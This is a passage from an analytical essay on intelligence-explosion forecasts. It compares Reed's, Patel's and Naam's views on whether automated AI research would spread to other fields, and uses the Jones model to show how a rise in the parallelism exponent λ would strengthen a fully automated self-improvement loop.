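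Reed's argument is a bigger problem for Patel than for Naam. In May, Reed still counted Patel among those who thought an intelligence explosion would require AI to spread widely through the economy. By November, Patel expected automated AI research to bring AI to the level of the best experts in every field soon afterwards. Patel's comparison with mathematics supports rapid progress in AI research, where companies have their own chips, code and test results. It does little to show that the gains would extend to fields where the evidence is in other people's factories, hospitals and offices. Naam already accepts that AI is superhuman in some fields, and a narrow explosion would add to those fields without producing the general superintelligence he doubts.

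### What could strengthen the loop

Naam leaves open that the self-improvement loop could strengthen, and his September essay has a section on what could accelerate progress. His October findings suggest this could happen if agents completed longer research tasks without help, companies got more experiments out of each token, or training and longer thinking brought larger gains for the same compute. The breakthrough he names explicitly is an improvement in how well agents divide up problems.

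Such a breakthrough would matter far more after full automation than it does today. In the Jones model, it would raise λ, the exponent that reflects how well researchers work in parallel, and loop strength would rise in proportion. An increase in λ from 0.4 to 0.55 would lift a partly automated loop from 0.2 to less than 0.3, which changes little, but it would lift a fully automated loop from 0.8 to 1.1.
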